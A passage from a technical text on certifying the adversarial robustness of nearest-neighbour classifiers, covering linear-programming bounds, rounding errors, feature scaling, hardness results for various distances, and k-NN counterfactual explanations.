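For the reduced program for b₁, the correct weights are (5/6, 5/6) and the optimal value is 0.225. Suppose the solver returns (0.834, 0.833). Then c·λ is 0.225105, slightly above the true optimum, so it is not a valid lower bound. Dividing c·λ by ‖Aᵀλ‖₁, which is 1.0005, gives a valid bound of 0.22499, almost as large as the optimum. As before, the smallest result over all other-label points is a lower bound on ε*, and one-bisector bounds are enough for the points the search skipped.

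The final sums and the division also involve rounding. We can do them with exact fractions, since every double-precision number is a fraction, or round each step in the direction that makes the bound smaller. Either method takes much less work than solving the program again.

Dividing by the norm is enough here because the objective is a norm. Neumaier and Shcherbina's *Safe bounds in linear and mixed-integer linear programming* (2004) gives a correction for general linear programs. Each condition in the dual program corresponds to a variable in the original program. If the approximate weights violate a condition by r, the correction subtracts r times the largest value that the corresponding variable can take, so it needs known limits on the variables. Keil's *Verified Linear Programming* describes a related bound by Jansson that also covers variables without such limits.

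These corrections are easy to get wrong. In *A Review of Computation of Mathematically Rigorous Bounds on Optima*, Guilbeau, Hossain and colleagues found sign errors in two of Neumaier and Shcherbina's published formulas, which dozens of later papers had cited without reporting the mistake. In one test problem with a minimum of −18,000, the original formula gave a lower bound of −3,022.57, which is invalid because it is above the minimum. The corrected formula gave −18,962.81, which is loose but valid. Guilbeau and colleagues recommend interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range certain to contain it.

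Another option is an exact rational solver, which represents all numbers as fractions. Such solvers can save time by using ordinary arithmetic to find a candidate corner and exact arithmetic to check it. One of them, QSopt_ex, was only moderately slower than ordinary solvers in earlier tests on linear programs. When a search must solve many programs, repairing approximate dual solutions can be faster. In *Valid Linear Programming Bounds for Exact Mixed-Integer Programming*, Steffy and Wolter (2013) developed a general repair method and found it faster than solving a series of linear programs exactly.

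### Rounding errors in neural network verifiers

Rounding has caused false guarantees even in complete verifiers for neural networks, which are meant to prove or disprove robustness in every case. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested a complete verifier that uses the Gurobi solver. They looked for inputs very close to the limit the verifier would certify, and ran the networks using five software implementations. In 82 of 320 cases, they found a perturbation within the certified radius that changed the prediction.

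*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) showed that the error can be much larger if someone designs the network to mislead the verifier. The verifier's answer was then completely wrong with three different solvers. Certifying a slightly smaller radius as a safety margin does not solve the problem in general because, as Jia and Rinard point out, the difference between the true and claimed radius can be much larger than the margin.

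For ordinary networks the practical risk seems small. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) examined a certifier that does its own calculations in exact arithmetic but assumes the network does too. On three normally trained image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. A search of the test images at the usual radii, between 0.141 and 0.3, found none. It did find some after Murray altered the networks in a way that increased their rounding errors but hardly changed their accuracy. Murray's own certifier bounds the network's rounding error across all permitted perturbations and takes milliseconds per input.

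For 1-NN too, even an exact rational solver finds the radius of an ideal classifier that compares distances without rounding, while the classifier in use rounds them. If each squared distance it computes is wrong by at most e, it might choose xⱼ when xᵢ is still closer by as much as 2e in squared distance. Lowering every right-hand side by 2e allows for this. By the formula above, this lowers the one-bisector bound by e/‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖₁.

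In single precision, which has about seven digits, the worst-case rounding error for a squared distance of 100 over 784 features is about 0.005. This lowers the bound by only 0.0001 if ‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖₁ is 50, but can lower it to zero if xᵢ and xⱼ are near-duplicates. The drop to zero reflects the classifier's actual behaviour, since rounding alone may decide which of the two points it computes as closer.

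### What scaling does to the classifier

Scaling can help the solver, but it can also change the problem. Multiplying all features by the same positive number multiplies every distance, including the radius, by that number, so the nearest neighbours and predictions stay the same. For example, dividing pixel values that range from 0 to 255 by 255 changes a radius of 8 brightness levels to 8/255, or about 0.031.

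Min–max scaling usually treats each feature separately. It replaces the value xₖ of feature k with

(xₖ − minₖ) / (maxₖ − minₖ),

where minₖ and maxₖ are the smallest and largest values of that feature. In the worked example, both features of the training points range from 0.2 to 0.8, so this divides both by 0.6. The radius rises from 0.20 to 0.33, although the classifier is no more robust than before.

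If features have different ranges, min–max scaling can change the nearest neighbour. Suppose a patient is 40 years old and has a temperature of 37.2 °C. One training patient, who has an infection, is also 40 and has a temperature of 39 °C. Another, who has no infection, is 44 and has a temperature of 37 °C. All other training patients are farther away, with or without scaling. Ages in the training set range from 20 to 80 and temperatures from 36 to 40 °C. Scaling therefore divides age differences by 60 and temperature differences by 4, which changes the nearest neighbour from the infected patient to the uninfected one.

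| | Distance to patient with infection | Distance to patient without infection | Prediction | ℓ∞ radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original features | 1.80 | 4.00 | Infection | 1.07 |
| After min–max scaling | 0.45 | 0.08 | No infection | 0.17 |

In the original units, a four-year difference in age adds more to the distance than a difference of 1.8 °C, but after scaling it adds much less. The two radii therefore belong to classifiers with opposite predictions. They also allow different simultaneous changes, just over one year and one degree for the first and about 10 years and 0.7 °C for the second.

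After min–max scaling, a radius of 0.1 lets each feature change by up to 10% of its range in the data. This may be a sensible way to compare features, but it may not model measurement error realistically. The linear program can keep the scaled distances and measure the perturbation in other units. If uₖ is the size of one unit of error in the scaled feature k, the limits become −uₖt ≤ δₖ ≤ uₖt. These limits are still linear, so the result is still exact.

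One can also rescale the variables inside the program without changing the classifier, by writing δₖ as a constant times a new variable and adjusting the coefficients to match. This is the right choice when the original distances are meaningful and rescaling is needed only for the solver's accuracy.

#### Outliers and new values

Min–max scaling depends on the smallest and largest values of each feature, so a single mistake can change every prediction. If someone enters a temperature of 39.0 as 390, the range grows from 4 to 354 degrees. All normal temperatures then fit into about 1% of the scale, and temperature has almost no effect on the distances. The prediction for the patient in the example becomes "infection" again, because it now depends on age. A radius of 0.1 would then allow the temperature to change by 35 degrees.

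New inputs can also lie outside the range of the training data. A patient with a temperature of 40.6 °C has a scaled value of 1.15. If the box constraints require values between 0 and 1, every permitted perturbation must lower this feature by at least 0.15. The program then returns a radius of at least 0.15, even if a much smaller change would alter the prediction. Replacing 1.15 with 1 avoids this problem, but it changes the input and possibly its label. It is better to base the box constraints on the feature's possible values. If temperatures can range from 35 to 43 °C, the scaled limits are −0.25 and 1.75.

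The minimum and maximum should come from the training data alone. If they also depend on the test data, the test inputs affect the classifier, and the radius for one patient can change when another joins the test set. The scaling also has to stay fixed while the search changes z. If each perturbed input could shift the minimum or maximum, the distances between the training points would change during the search, and the constraints would no longer be linear.

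## Which distances keep the problem linear

Rescaling the features can change which training points are nearest, but the classifier still compares Euclidean distances, so the linear programs still work. Many nearest-neighbour classifiers use other distances, some of which also lead to linear constraints, while others make the exact radius NP-hard to compute.

The method depends on the term ‖δ‖² cancelling when we compare two squared Euclidean distances. The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ distances use absolute differences, so their nonlinear dependence on δ varies from one training point to the next and does not cancel.

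### How bisectors bend

Take the red and blue points from the first section and shift both by (0.1, 0.3), so that red is at (0.1, 0.3) and blue at (0.9, 0.7). Their Euclidean bisector is the straight line 2x + y = 1.5. The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ bisectors also pass through the midpoint (0.5, 0.5), but each has three straight pieces:

| Height of the input | ℓ1 bisector | ℓ∞ bisector |
|---|---|---|
| y below 0.3 | x = 0.7 | x + y = 0.8 |
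| y from 0.3 to 0.7 | x + y = 1 | x = 0.5 |
| y above 0.7 | x = 0.3 | x + y = 1.2 |

The ℓ1 column is easy to check. An input below both points is 0.4 farther from blue than from red vertically, so it ties when it is 0.4 closer to blue horizontally, at x = 0.7. An input above both points is 0.4 farther from red vertically, so it ties at x = 0.3.

These bends make the cells non-convex. Under ℓ1 distance, (0.7, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) are both on the edge of the blue cell, but their midpoint, (0.6, 0.3), is closer to red (0.5) than to blue (0.7). Under ℓ∞ distance, the same happens with (0.5, 0.5) and (0.3, 0.9), whose midpoint is 0.4 from red and 0.5 from blue. No list of linear inequalities can describe such a cell. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell therefore used a heuristic for distances other than Euclidean. They moved an input in small steps and stopped when the next step would have taken it out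 of its cell.

The pieces are still flat. *Tropical bisectors and Voronoi diagrams* (2019) proves this for every norm whose unit ball, the set of vectors of length at most 1, has flat faces. In two dimensions, the unit ball is a diamond for ℓ1 and a square for ℓ∞. We could therefore solve a linear program for each combination of pieces, but there are too many combinations. Under ℓ1 distance, each feature of the input can be below, between or above the values of the two training points. With 25 features, this gives 3²⁵, or about 850 billion, combinations for a single pair. Integer programming, which Contardo and colleagues used for ℓ1 distance, can search these combinations more efficiently, but it isn't guaranteed to run in polynomial time.

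Under ℓ1 distance, ties can also fill whole regions. For example, every input with x ≤ 0.2 and y ≥ 0.6 is equally far from a red point at (0.2, 0.2) and a blue point at (0.6, 0.6). The input (0.1, 0.5) is red, and raising its second feature by 0.1 produces a tie. Blue becomes strictly closer only if the changes to the two features total more than 0.2. The ℓ1 radius is therefore 0.1 if ties count as a change of label and 0.2 if ties are labelled red. Under Euclidean distance, the tie rule does not affect the radius unless training points coincide.

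### Nine combinations of distance and norm

Voráček and Hein determined how hard the exact radius is to compute for each combination of these distances and perturbation norms, with features restricted to [0, 1]:

| Classifier's distance | ℓ1 perturbations | ℓ2 perturbations | ℓ∞ perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | NP-hard | NP-hard | Polynomial |
| ℓ2 (Euclidean) | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial |
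| ℓ∞ | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

Barceló and colleagues independently reached the same result for two of these cases. They found the problem tractable for ℓ2 and NP-complete for ℓ1 when the classifier's distance is also the perturbation norm.

#### Why one ℓ1 case is easy

With ℓ1 distance and ℓ∞ perturbations, no solver is needed. Suppose every feature may change by up to r, and we want to bring the input closer to xⱼ than to xᵢ. Each feature contributes separately to the two distances. Moving a feature towards its value in xⱼ reduces the distance to xⱼ by the amount moved, and reduces the distance to xᵢ by at most that amount. So the best perturbation moves every feature by r towards its value in xⱼ, stopping if it reaches that value.

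This move does not depend on xᵢ, so it is the best one against all predicted-label points at once. For each pair (xᵢ, xⱼ), we find the smallest r at which the moved input is at least as close to xⱼ as to xᵢ. This takes time proportional to d log d, because the difference between the two distances is piecewise linear in r and we can sort the values of r where its slope changes. The largest such r over all xᵢ is the exact answer for xⱼ, and the smallest of these answers over all xⱼ is ε*. If all training points are in the valid range, the move never leaves it, so box constraints have no effect.

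In the worked example, the input z = (0.2, 0.3) is at ℓ1 distance 0.1 from a₁, 0.5 from a₂, 0.8 from b₁ and 0.9 from b₂. Moving each feature by r towards b₁ gives distances of 0.8 − 2r to b₁, 0.1 + 2r to a₁ and 0.5 to a₂. The distance to b₁ equals the distance to a₂ at r = 0.15 and the distance to a₁ at r = 0.175, so the value for b₁ is 0.175. The value for b₂ is 0.20. The radius is therefore 0.175, with b₁ nearest after the change, whereas the Euclidean classifier has a radius of 0.20, with b₂ nearest.

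This argument fails for ℓ1 and ℓ2 perturbations because the features share a limit on total change, so changing one leaves less room to change the others. Voráček and Hein prove hardness by a reduction from the knapsack problem, the problem of choosing items with enough total value while staying within a weight limit. The proof represents each item as a feature and places two training points so that changing a feature helps only near the end of a move whose size depends on the item's weight. Deciding which features to change is then equivalent to packing the knapsack, so the problem is NP-hard even with only two training points.

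#### Why ℓ∞ distance is hard

The proof for ℓ∞ distance starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "p or q or not r". Each variable gets a feature, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and there is one extra feature. Each clause becomes a training point with the predicted label. Its features are −1 for a plain variable, 2 for a negated one and 0 otherwise, so with three variables the clause above becomes (−1, −1, 2, 0). The only training point with a different label is (0, 0, 0, 3) in this example.

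The extra feature of a valid input is at most 1, so the input is at distance 2 or more from the other-label point. Its distance from the clause's point is at most 2, and is exactly 2 only if p = 1, q = 1 or r = 0, that is, if the clause is true. The other-label point can therefore be as close as all the clause points only if the input satisfies every clause. Finding any valid input with a changed label would solve the 3-SAT problem. This argument does not depend on the size of the perturbation, so the result holds for all three norms.

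The constructed training points have features of −1, 2 and 3, outside the range allowed for inputs. If all training points were valid inputs, moving z onto a point with another label would always change the label, so the existence question would be trivial. For ℓ∞ perturbations, we can fix this by shrinking the construction until every point fits into [0, 1] and replacing the original box with a limit on the perturbation. The published proof does not cover ℓ1 and ℓ2 perturbations with training points inside the valid range.

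### Bounds for the hard cases

When the classifier uses ℓ∞ distance, a bound from a single pair of training points is still quick to compute, taking time proportional to d for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ perturbations and to d log d for ℓ2 perturbations. As with one-bisector bounds, we take the largest bound for each training point with a different label, then the smallest of these values.

A weaker bound, half the distance gap from the earlier sections, is available for any distance d that satisfies the triangle inequality:

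ε* ≥ ½ (minⱼ d(z, xⱼ) − minᵢ d(z, xᵢ)).

Here j ranges over the other-label points and i over the predicted-label points. The argument is the same as for Euclidean distance, and the inputs need not be vectors. For example, the bound holds for words compared by the number of single-letter edits needed to turn one into the other. But it holds only if the size of the perturbation is measured with the same distance the classifier uses.

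In the worked example, the ℓ1 gap is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, so the ℓ1 radius of the ℓ1 classifier is at least 0.35. Computing this radius exactly is NP-hard in general, but here the perturbation (0.35, 0) produces a tie between a₁ and b₁, so the radius is exactly 0.35. Dividing the ℓ1 bound by √d gives a lower bound on the ℓ2 radius, since a vector with ℓ2 norm s has ℓ1 norm at most √d · s. The exact ℓ∞ radius is also a lower bound on the ℓ2 radius, because a vector's ℓ2 norm is never smaller than its ℓ∞ norm.

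Such bounds can be nearly as informative as exact values. Voráček and Hein trained an MNIST prototype classifier with ℓ∞ distance and measured its robustness to ℓ∞ perturbations. The mean bound was 0.3545 from the triangle inequality, 0.3560 from pairs and 0.3616 from pairs with box constraints. At a radius of 0.3, the bounds certified 78.68% of test images and the classifier got 78.86% right under attack, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.18 percentage points.

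### Other distances with flat bisectors

The Euclidean norm and its linear transformations are the only norms whose bisectors are all flat, a classical result that *Orthogonality in Generalized Minkowski Spaces* (2016) restates. *Is it possible to determine a point lying in a simplex* (2015) proves that, with three or more features, every other norm has a bisector so far from flat that it does not fit between any two parallel hyperplanes.

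Some measures of dissimilarity that are not norms also have flat bisectors. Cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors, is one of them, because the length of the input cancels when we compare two training points. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure for proportions such as word frequencies, is another. The divergence of an input x from a training point p is the sum of xₖ log(xₖ/pₖ) over all features. The terms xₖ log xₖ are the same for every training point, so x is at least as close to xⱼ as to xᵢ when

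Σₖ xₖ log(xⱼₖ/xᵢₖ) ≥ 0,

which is linear in x. *Bregman Voronoi Diagrams* (2007) covers a whole family of divergences with this property, including squared Euclidean distance. The order of the arguments matters, since measuring the divergence of p from x generally gives curved bisectors.

All these cases can be written as power diagrams, which compare squared Euclidean distances after subtracting a fixed number for each point. According to *Hyperbolic Voronoi diagrams made easy* (2009), Aurenhammer proved that every diagram with flat bisectors is equivalent to a power diagram. The subtracted numbers affect only the right-hand sides of the constraints.

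#### Learned Mahalanobis distances

A Mahalanobis distance first applies a linear map G to the features and then measures Euclidean distance. With M = GᵀG, its square is

‖G(x − x′)‖² = (x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′).

Separate rescaling of each feature is a special case with a diagonal G, and the reduction to 25 PCA features uses a G with 25 rows. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Robust Metric Learning*, extended the exact method to these distances. The quadratic term is now δᵀMδ, which again cancels, leaving

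2(xⱼ − xᵢ)ᵀMδ ≥ ‖G(z − xⱼ)‖² − ‖G(z − xᵢ)‖².

The perturbation δ still refers to the original features, so the result needs no conversion. Suppose the second feature counts double in the worked example. The constraint for b₁ against a₁ becomes 1.2δ₁ + 2.4δ₂ ≥ 0.48, which requires an ℓ∞ change of at least 0.133. A change of this size in both features also satisfies the constraint against a₂, while b₂ still requires 0.20. The radius therefore falls from 0.20 to 0.133.

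Metric-learning methods choose M from the training data, usually to improve accuracy. Wang and colleagues computed exact ℓ2 radii for 1-NN with several such distances. NCA and LMNN are two established methods. The new method, ARML, adjusts M to increase the one-bisector bounds of the training points. The table gives the percentage of MNIST test images that the classifier gets wrong, or could get wrong after a perturbation of the stated size:

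| Distance | No perturbation | ℓ2 size 0.5 | ℓ2 size 1.0 | ℓ2 size 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 3.3% | 11.2% | 27.4% | 52.1% |
| NCA | 2.5% | 14.0% | 45.2% | 83.9% |
| LMNN | 3.2% | 64.1% | 99.9% | 100% |
| ARML | 2.4% | 8.9% | 22.2% | 45.5% |

LMNN was about as accurate as Euclidean distance on unchanged images but far less robust. This may be because it gives large weights to directions in which digits hardly vary, so a small change to the pixels moves an image a long way under the learned distance. NCA and LMNN were also less robust than Euclidean distance on four of the other five datasets. The exception was Splice, where Euclidean distance already misclassified 32% of the unperturbed test points. ARML was at least as robust as Euclidean distance on all six datasets.

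### Distances on neural-network features

Another option is to pass images through a neural network φ and compare the resulting feature vectors by Euclidean distance. The cancellation still works, and the condition for xⱼ to be at least as close as xᵢ is

2(φ(xⱼ) − φ(xᵢ))·φ(x) ≥ ‖φ(xⱼ)‖² − ‖φ(xᵢ)‖².

This is linear in φ(x), but φ(x) is not linear in the pixels. In a ReLU network, φ(x) is linear only for a fixed pattern of active units, which brings back the exponential number of cases from the first section.

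We can still treat the feature vector as the variable and find the smallest change to it that alters the label. If this change has size r, every image whose features lie within r of φ(z) keeps the predicted label. This certificate is valid but may be too cautious, because the solver can choose a feature vector that no image produces.

Voráček and Hein used this approach with LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which matches human judgements of image similarity better than pixel distances do. LPIPS compares the activations in several layers of a fixed network, here AlexNet. It scales the activation vector at each image position to a fixed length, so the feature vectors lie on a product of spheres. Their entries are also never negative. Adding these facts as constraints made the certified radii much larger. The spherical constraints are not convex, but the dual problem still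 gives a valid lower bound and requires a search over only one number.

On CIFAR-10, the resulting prototype classifier labelled 80.3% of test images correctly, compared with 49.2% for their prototypes with Euclidean pixel distance. At the LPIPS radius they tested, they certified 40.5% of the images, and 70.3% withstood an attack designed for this distance. The true robust accuracy lies between these figures, so the result is not exact. An earlier neural network trained against LPIPS attacks had an accuracy of 71.6%, which fell to 9.8% under attack.

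The classifier was much less robust to ordinary pixel changes. Under attack, its accuracy was:

| Largest change to any pixel value | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | 49% |
| 2/255 | 23% |
| 4/255 | 2% |
| 8/255 | 0% |

A certificate in feature space gives one in pixel space only if we know how much the network can magnify a change. If the distance between feature vectors is never more than L times the distance between the images, a feature radius r guarantees a pixel radius of r/L. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* proves this and encourages a small L during training by penalising large feature changes under random noise. A smaller L also brings the features of different images closer together, so r shrinks too and the guarantee may not improve.

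With one prototype per digit, the trained MNIST model kept about 53% accuracy when an attack could change each pixel by 0.20, while the accuracy of models without the penalty fell almost to zero. But training does not enforce the limit on L. When it ended, 25% of the sampled image pairs on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 still exceeded the limit, so r/L is not a certified radius for these networks.

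## Classifiers that vote over several neighbours

When a Euclidean classifier votes over several neighbours, the distance comparisons stay linear, so linear programs can still find the exact radius. The number of programs makes this difficult, because a 1-NN search needs at most one for each training point, while a k-NN search has to consider sets of k training points, and there are far more of those.

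### One cell for each set of neighbours

The vote depends only on which k training points are nearest, not on their order. All inputs with the same k nearest points therefore get the same label, and they form an order-k Voronoi cell. An input belongs to the cell of a set of k training points when each point in the set is at least as close to it as each of the n − k points outside. These k(n − k) comparisons are linear constraints like the ones for 1-NN, so the cell is convex and one program finds its closest point to z. The exact method solves a program for every set whose vote differs from the predicted label, and keeps the smallest value.

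In the worked example, the training points are a₁ = (0.2, 0.2), a₂ = (0.2, 0.8), b₁ = (0.8, 0.5) and b₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and the input is z = (0.2, 0.3). A 3-NN classifier has four possible sets of neighbours, each of which leaves out one point:

| Three nearest points | Label | Smallest ℓ∞ change | Smallest ℓ2 change |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁, a₂, b₁ | A | 0 (contains z) | 0 (contains z) |
| a₁, a₂, b₂ | A | not needed | not needed |
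| a₁, b₁, b₂ | B | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| a₂, b₁, b₂ | B | 0.217 | 0.301 |

The program for a₁, b₁ and b₂ compares each of them with a₂. Its constraints are δ₂ ≤ 0.2, 1.2δ₁ − 0.6δ₂ ≥ 0.15 and 0.8δ₁ ≥ 0.16, and the perturbation (0.2, 0) is optimal. At the resulting input, (0.4, 0.3), a₁ is still by far the closest point, at a distance of 0.22, but b₁ is second, and b₂ ties with a₂ for third. If the tie goes to b₂, the two B points outvote a₁.

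Only one feature has to change, so ε* is 0.20 in all three norms. For 1-NN, ε* was 0.20 in ℓ∞, 0.325 in ℓ1 and 0.283 in ℓ2. Using more neighbours can therefore make a prediction less robust.

Some of the constraints are unnecessary, as with 1-NN. For two labels and odd k, Barceló and colleagues describe a change of label as requiring some (k + 1)/2 points with the new label to be at least as close as all but at most (k − 1)/2 of the points with the old label. A reduced program for 3-NN therefore leaves out one A point and has constraints that make two chosen B points at least as close as every other A point. In the example this gives two programs with two constraints each. The smallest value is still 0.20 in all three norms. The program that leaves out a₂ has an ℓ2 value of 0.295, compared with 0.301 for the full cell of a₂, b₁ and b₂, because it does not require a₂ to be at least as close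 as a₁. Wang and colleagues set up their quadratic programs in the same way.

### How quickly the number of programs grows

There are "n choose k" ways to pick k training points from n. The table gives the counts for 1,000 training points, and the last two columns assume 500 points with each of two labels.

| k | Sets of k points | Constraints per cell | Reduced programs | Constraints per reduced program |
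|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 999 | 500 | 500 |
| 3 | 166,167,000 | 2,991 | 62,375,000 | 998 |
| 5 | 8.25 trillion | 4,975 | 2.58 trillion | 1,494 |

If each reduced program took a millisecond, one test input would take half a second for k = 1, 17 hours for k = 3 and 82 years for k = 5. The total is still polynomial in n for any fixed k, but doubling the training set multiplies the number of sets by about 8 for k = 3 and by about 32 for k = 5. Using quick bounds to skip programs worked well for 1-NN but doesn't solve the problem here, because even listing the 2.58 trillion programs for k = 5 takes too long.

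Many of the cells are empty. For training points at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, no input has 0 and 2 as its two nearest points, since 1 is always closer than one of them. But with many features, checking whether a cell is empty usually requires a linear program.

If k is even, the vote can tie. Barceló and colleagues describe a 2-NN classifier on a line where odd numbers have one label and even numbers the other, so every input produces a tie. They therefore consider only odd k. With more than two labels, a label can win without a majority, as when two of five neighbours share a label and the other three each have a different one. The method can still use the full cells, because it can count the votes in each set, but the rule of (k + 1)/2 points no longer describes every change of label.

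### Counterfactual explanations

Much of the theory for several neighbours comes from research on explaining predictions. A counterfactual explanation is an input that is similar to the original but gets a different label. If a bank's classifier rejects a loan application, for example, a counterfactual might be the same application with a slightly higher income. Barceló and colleagues illustrate the idea with a 1-NN classifier that labels black-and-white images of handwritten digits as 4 or 9. For one image of a 4, the closest counterfactual differs in 13 of its 784 pixels, which mark the strokes that distinguish the two digits.

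The closest counterfactual is z + δ, where δ is the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Its distance from z is ε*. An algorithm that finds closest counterfactuals therefore also computes robustness radii, and a proof that one problem is hard applies to the other.

The two fields differ mainly in the restrictions they add. An applicant usually wants a particular new label, which makes the search targeted, and cannot change some features, such as age. Linear programs can handle both requirements. Contardo and colleagues, who add training points on demand, developed their integer program for this purpose. Barceló and colleagues used it in their experiments with ℓ1 distance.

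### Hardness as k grows

Barceló and colleagues prove that, for every fixed odd k, an algorithm can find the closest counterfactual under Euclidean distance in polynomial time. Their algorithm goes through the possible sets of neighbours, so its running time is n to a power proportional to k. A better algorithm might take time f(k) · n^c, where f can be any computable function but c is the same for every k. With 2ᵏ · n³, for example, going from k = 3 to k = 5 would quadruple the running time. Problems with such algorithms are called fixed-parameter tractable.

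Such an algorithm probably does not exist, because Barceló and colleagues also prove that the problem is W[1]-hard in k. W[1] plays a role like that of NP, but for running times of the form f(k) · n^c. An algorithm that fast for one W[1]-hard problem would give one for every problem in the class, which most researchers think is impossible. If they are right, the exponent of n has to keep growing with k. When k is part of the input rather than fixed, the problem is NP-complete.

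The proof starts from the clique problem, which is to decide whether a network contains k nodes that are all connected to each other. Each node becomes a positive training point at distance α from the test input, and k negative points lie at or extremely close to the input. A classifier with 2k − 1 neighbours then changes its prediction only if the input moves to where some k positive points are at least as close as the negative ones.

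The input has to move less if the k positive points are close together. For k = 2, it has to move 0.58α if the two points are α apart and 0.71α if they are 1.41α apart. The construction places connected nodes α apart and unconnected nodes slightly farther apart, so the radius reaches its lowest possible value only if the network contains a clique of k nodes. Computing the radius would therefore solve the clique problem.

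The construction needs more features than the square of the number of nodes, so it does not rule out faster methods for data with few features. The bisectors of n points divide a d-dimensional space into at most about n²ᵈ pieces, and within each piece the ranking of the points by distance stays the same. For a fixed number of features, the number of non-empty cells is therefore polynomial in n for any k. In practice this helps only when d is very small.

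#### Other distances and yes-or-no features

For ℓ1 distance and ℓ1 perturbations, the problem is NP-complete even with one neighbour, as the previous section described. Barceló and colleagues extend this result to every odd number of neighbours k by adding k − 1 training points near the input, half with each label. The votes of these added points cancel, so the two original points still determine the classification.

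They also study features that are either 0 or 1, with the Hamming distance, which counts the features on which two inputs differ. Finding the closest counterfactual is NP-complete here for every odd k, including k = 1. The difficulty is that each feature of the perturbed input must also be 0 or 1, which a linear program cannot enforce. The distance comparisons are still linear, because the Hamming distance equals the squared Euclidean distance for vectors of zeros and ones. If we let the features take any value between 0 and 1, the ℓ1 linear programs for 1-NN give a lower bound on the number of features that must change.

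NP-complete problems of moderate size can still be solved in practice. For k = 1, Barceló and colleagues solved the Hamming problem with an integer-programming solver and with a SAT solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. They report times below two minutes for data with hundreds of features and thousands of points.

#### Approximate answers

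*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) shows that, for one objective, even approximately optimal counterfactuals are hard to compute. The result covers k-NN models that take binary inputs and predict a number by averaging the neighbours' labels. The objective is the squared difference between the prediction and a requested value, plus a multiple of the cost of the change. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within a factor of 2^p(n) of the optimum, for any polynomial p, where n is the size of the model.

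The proof translates 3-SAT into a k-NN model. Each clause becomes eight training points, one for each way to set its three variables. Seven have label 0, and the one that violates the clause has an enormous label. The model averages as many neighbours as there are clauses, and the nearest points are always the ones that match the input. The prediction is therefore 0 if the input satisfies every clause and enormous otherwise. An algorithm with even a very poor guarantee would have to find an input with prediction 0 whenever one exists, which would solve 3-SAT.

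This is weaker than a proof that ε* is hard to approximate for ordinary k-NN classifiers. The objective becomes enormous because the prediction misses its target, not because the perturbation is large. In the proof, k is also one eighth of the number of training points, so the result does not apply to a fixed k such as 3 or 5. Artelt and colleagues point out that their results do not cover continuous features.

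### Searching only some of the cells

The practical methods for k > 1 compute an upper bound, a lower bound or both, rather than the exact value. Yang and colleagues search only a limited number of cells, 50 in the timing experiment described earlier. They take the training points with other labels that are closest to z, find the cell that contains each one, and solve the programs for those cells.

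The size of any perturbation found this way is a valid upper bound. Raising the limit on the number of cells does not eventually make the method exact, because it can search at most one cell for each training point with another label, and most cells contain no training point. With 1,000 points, two equally common labels and k = 3, it could search at most 500 of the 83 million sets of three neighbours that vote for the other label. In the worked example, b₂ lies in the cell of a₂, b₁ and b₂, so searching that cell alone gives an ℓ∞ bound of 0.217 instead of 0.20.

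Wang and colleagues choose the points greedily instead:

1. Pick (k + 1)/2 nearby training points that share another label.
2. Solve a quadratic program that makes all of them at least as close as every predicted-label point. If this is impossible, pick different points.
3. Choose (k − 1)/2 predicted-label points whose constraints have positive dual weights, which means that they held the solution back.
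4. Drop the constraints against those points and solve the program again.

For 3-NN in the example, step 2 makes both B points at least as close as both A points, which requires an ℓ2 perturbation of length 0.295. Only the constraints against a₁ have positive weights. Without those constraints, the second program gives (0.2, 0), with length 0.20. This happens to be the exact answer, but in larger problems the initial choice of points may be wrong.

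### A lower bound without solving any program

The one-bisector bounds for 1-NN extend to several neighbours. Let Cᵢⱼ be the size of the smallest perturbation that takes z to the bisector of the predicted-label point xᵢ and the other-label point xⱼ, or zero if z is already on xⱼ's side. To get the lower bound for 1-NN, we take the largest Cᵢⱼ over all xᵢ for each xⱼ, then the smallest of these values.

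With 3-NN, an other-label point xⱼ can help change the prediction even if one predicted-label point stays closer. That closer point could be the one with the largest Cᵢⱼ, so the second-largest value for each xⱼ is still a valid bound. Two other-label points must come close enough to change the prediction, so we can take the second-smallest of these bounds over all xⱼ. In general, with q = (k + 1)/2, Wang and colleagues take the q-th largest value for each xⱼ and then the q-th smallest of the results.

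In the example, the ℓ∞ values are 0.217 and 0.083 for b₁, and 0.20 twice for b₂. The second-largest value is 0.083 for b₁ and 0.20 for b₂, and the second-smallest of these is 0.20, which equals ε*. The computation takes about as long for large k as for small k, because it only picks different entries from the same table of pairwise values. For more than two labels, Wang and colleagues treat all labels except the predicted one as a single label. The bound remains valid but may be loose, because the other labels can split their votes.

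They tested both bounds on MNIST images of the digits 0 and 8. The table gives mean ℓ2 values for 100 correctly classified test images:

| k | Lower bound | Upper bound from the greedy method | Upper bound relative to lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.268 | 2.494 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 2.230 | 3.089 | 1.39 |
| 5 | 2.201 | 3.417 | 1.55 |
| 7 | 2.193 | 3.636 | 1.66 |
| 9 | 2.183 | 3.786 | 1.73 |

Wang and colleagues call the bounds tight, which is fair for k = 1 but not for k = 9. The lower bound falls slightly as k grows while the upper bound rises by half, so these results do not show whether nine neighbours make the predictions more robust than one. A simpler attack, which moves the image towards a nearby group of images with the other label, did worse than the greedy method throughout, with a mean of 2.894 for k = 1 and 4.173 for k = 9.

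### Expanding outwards from the input

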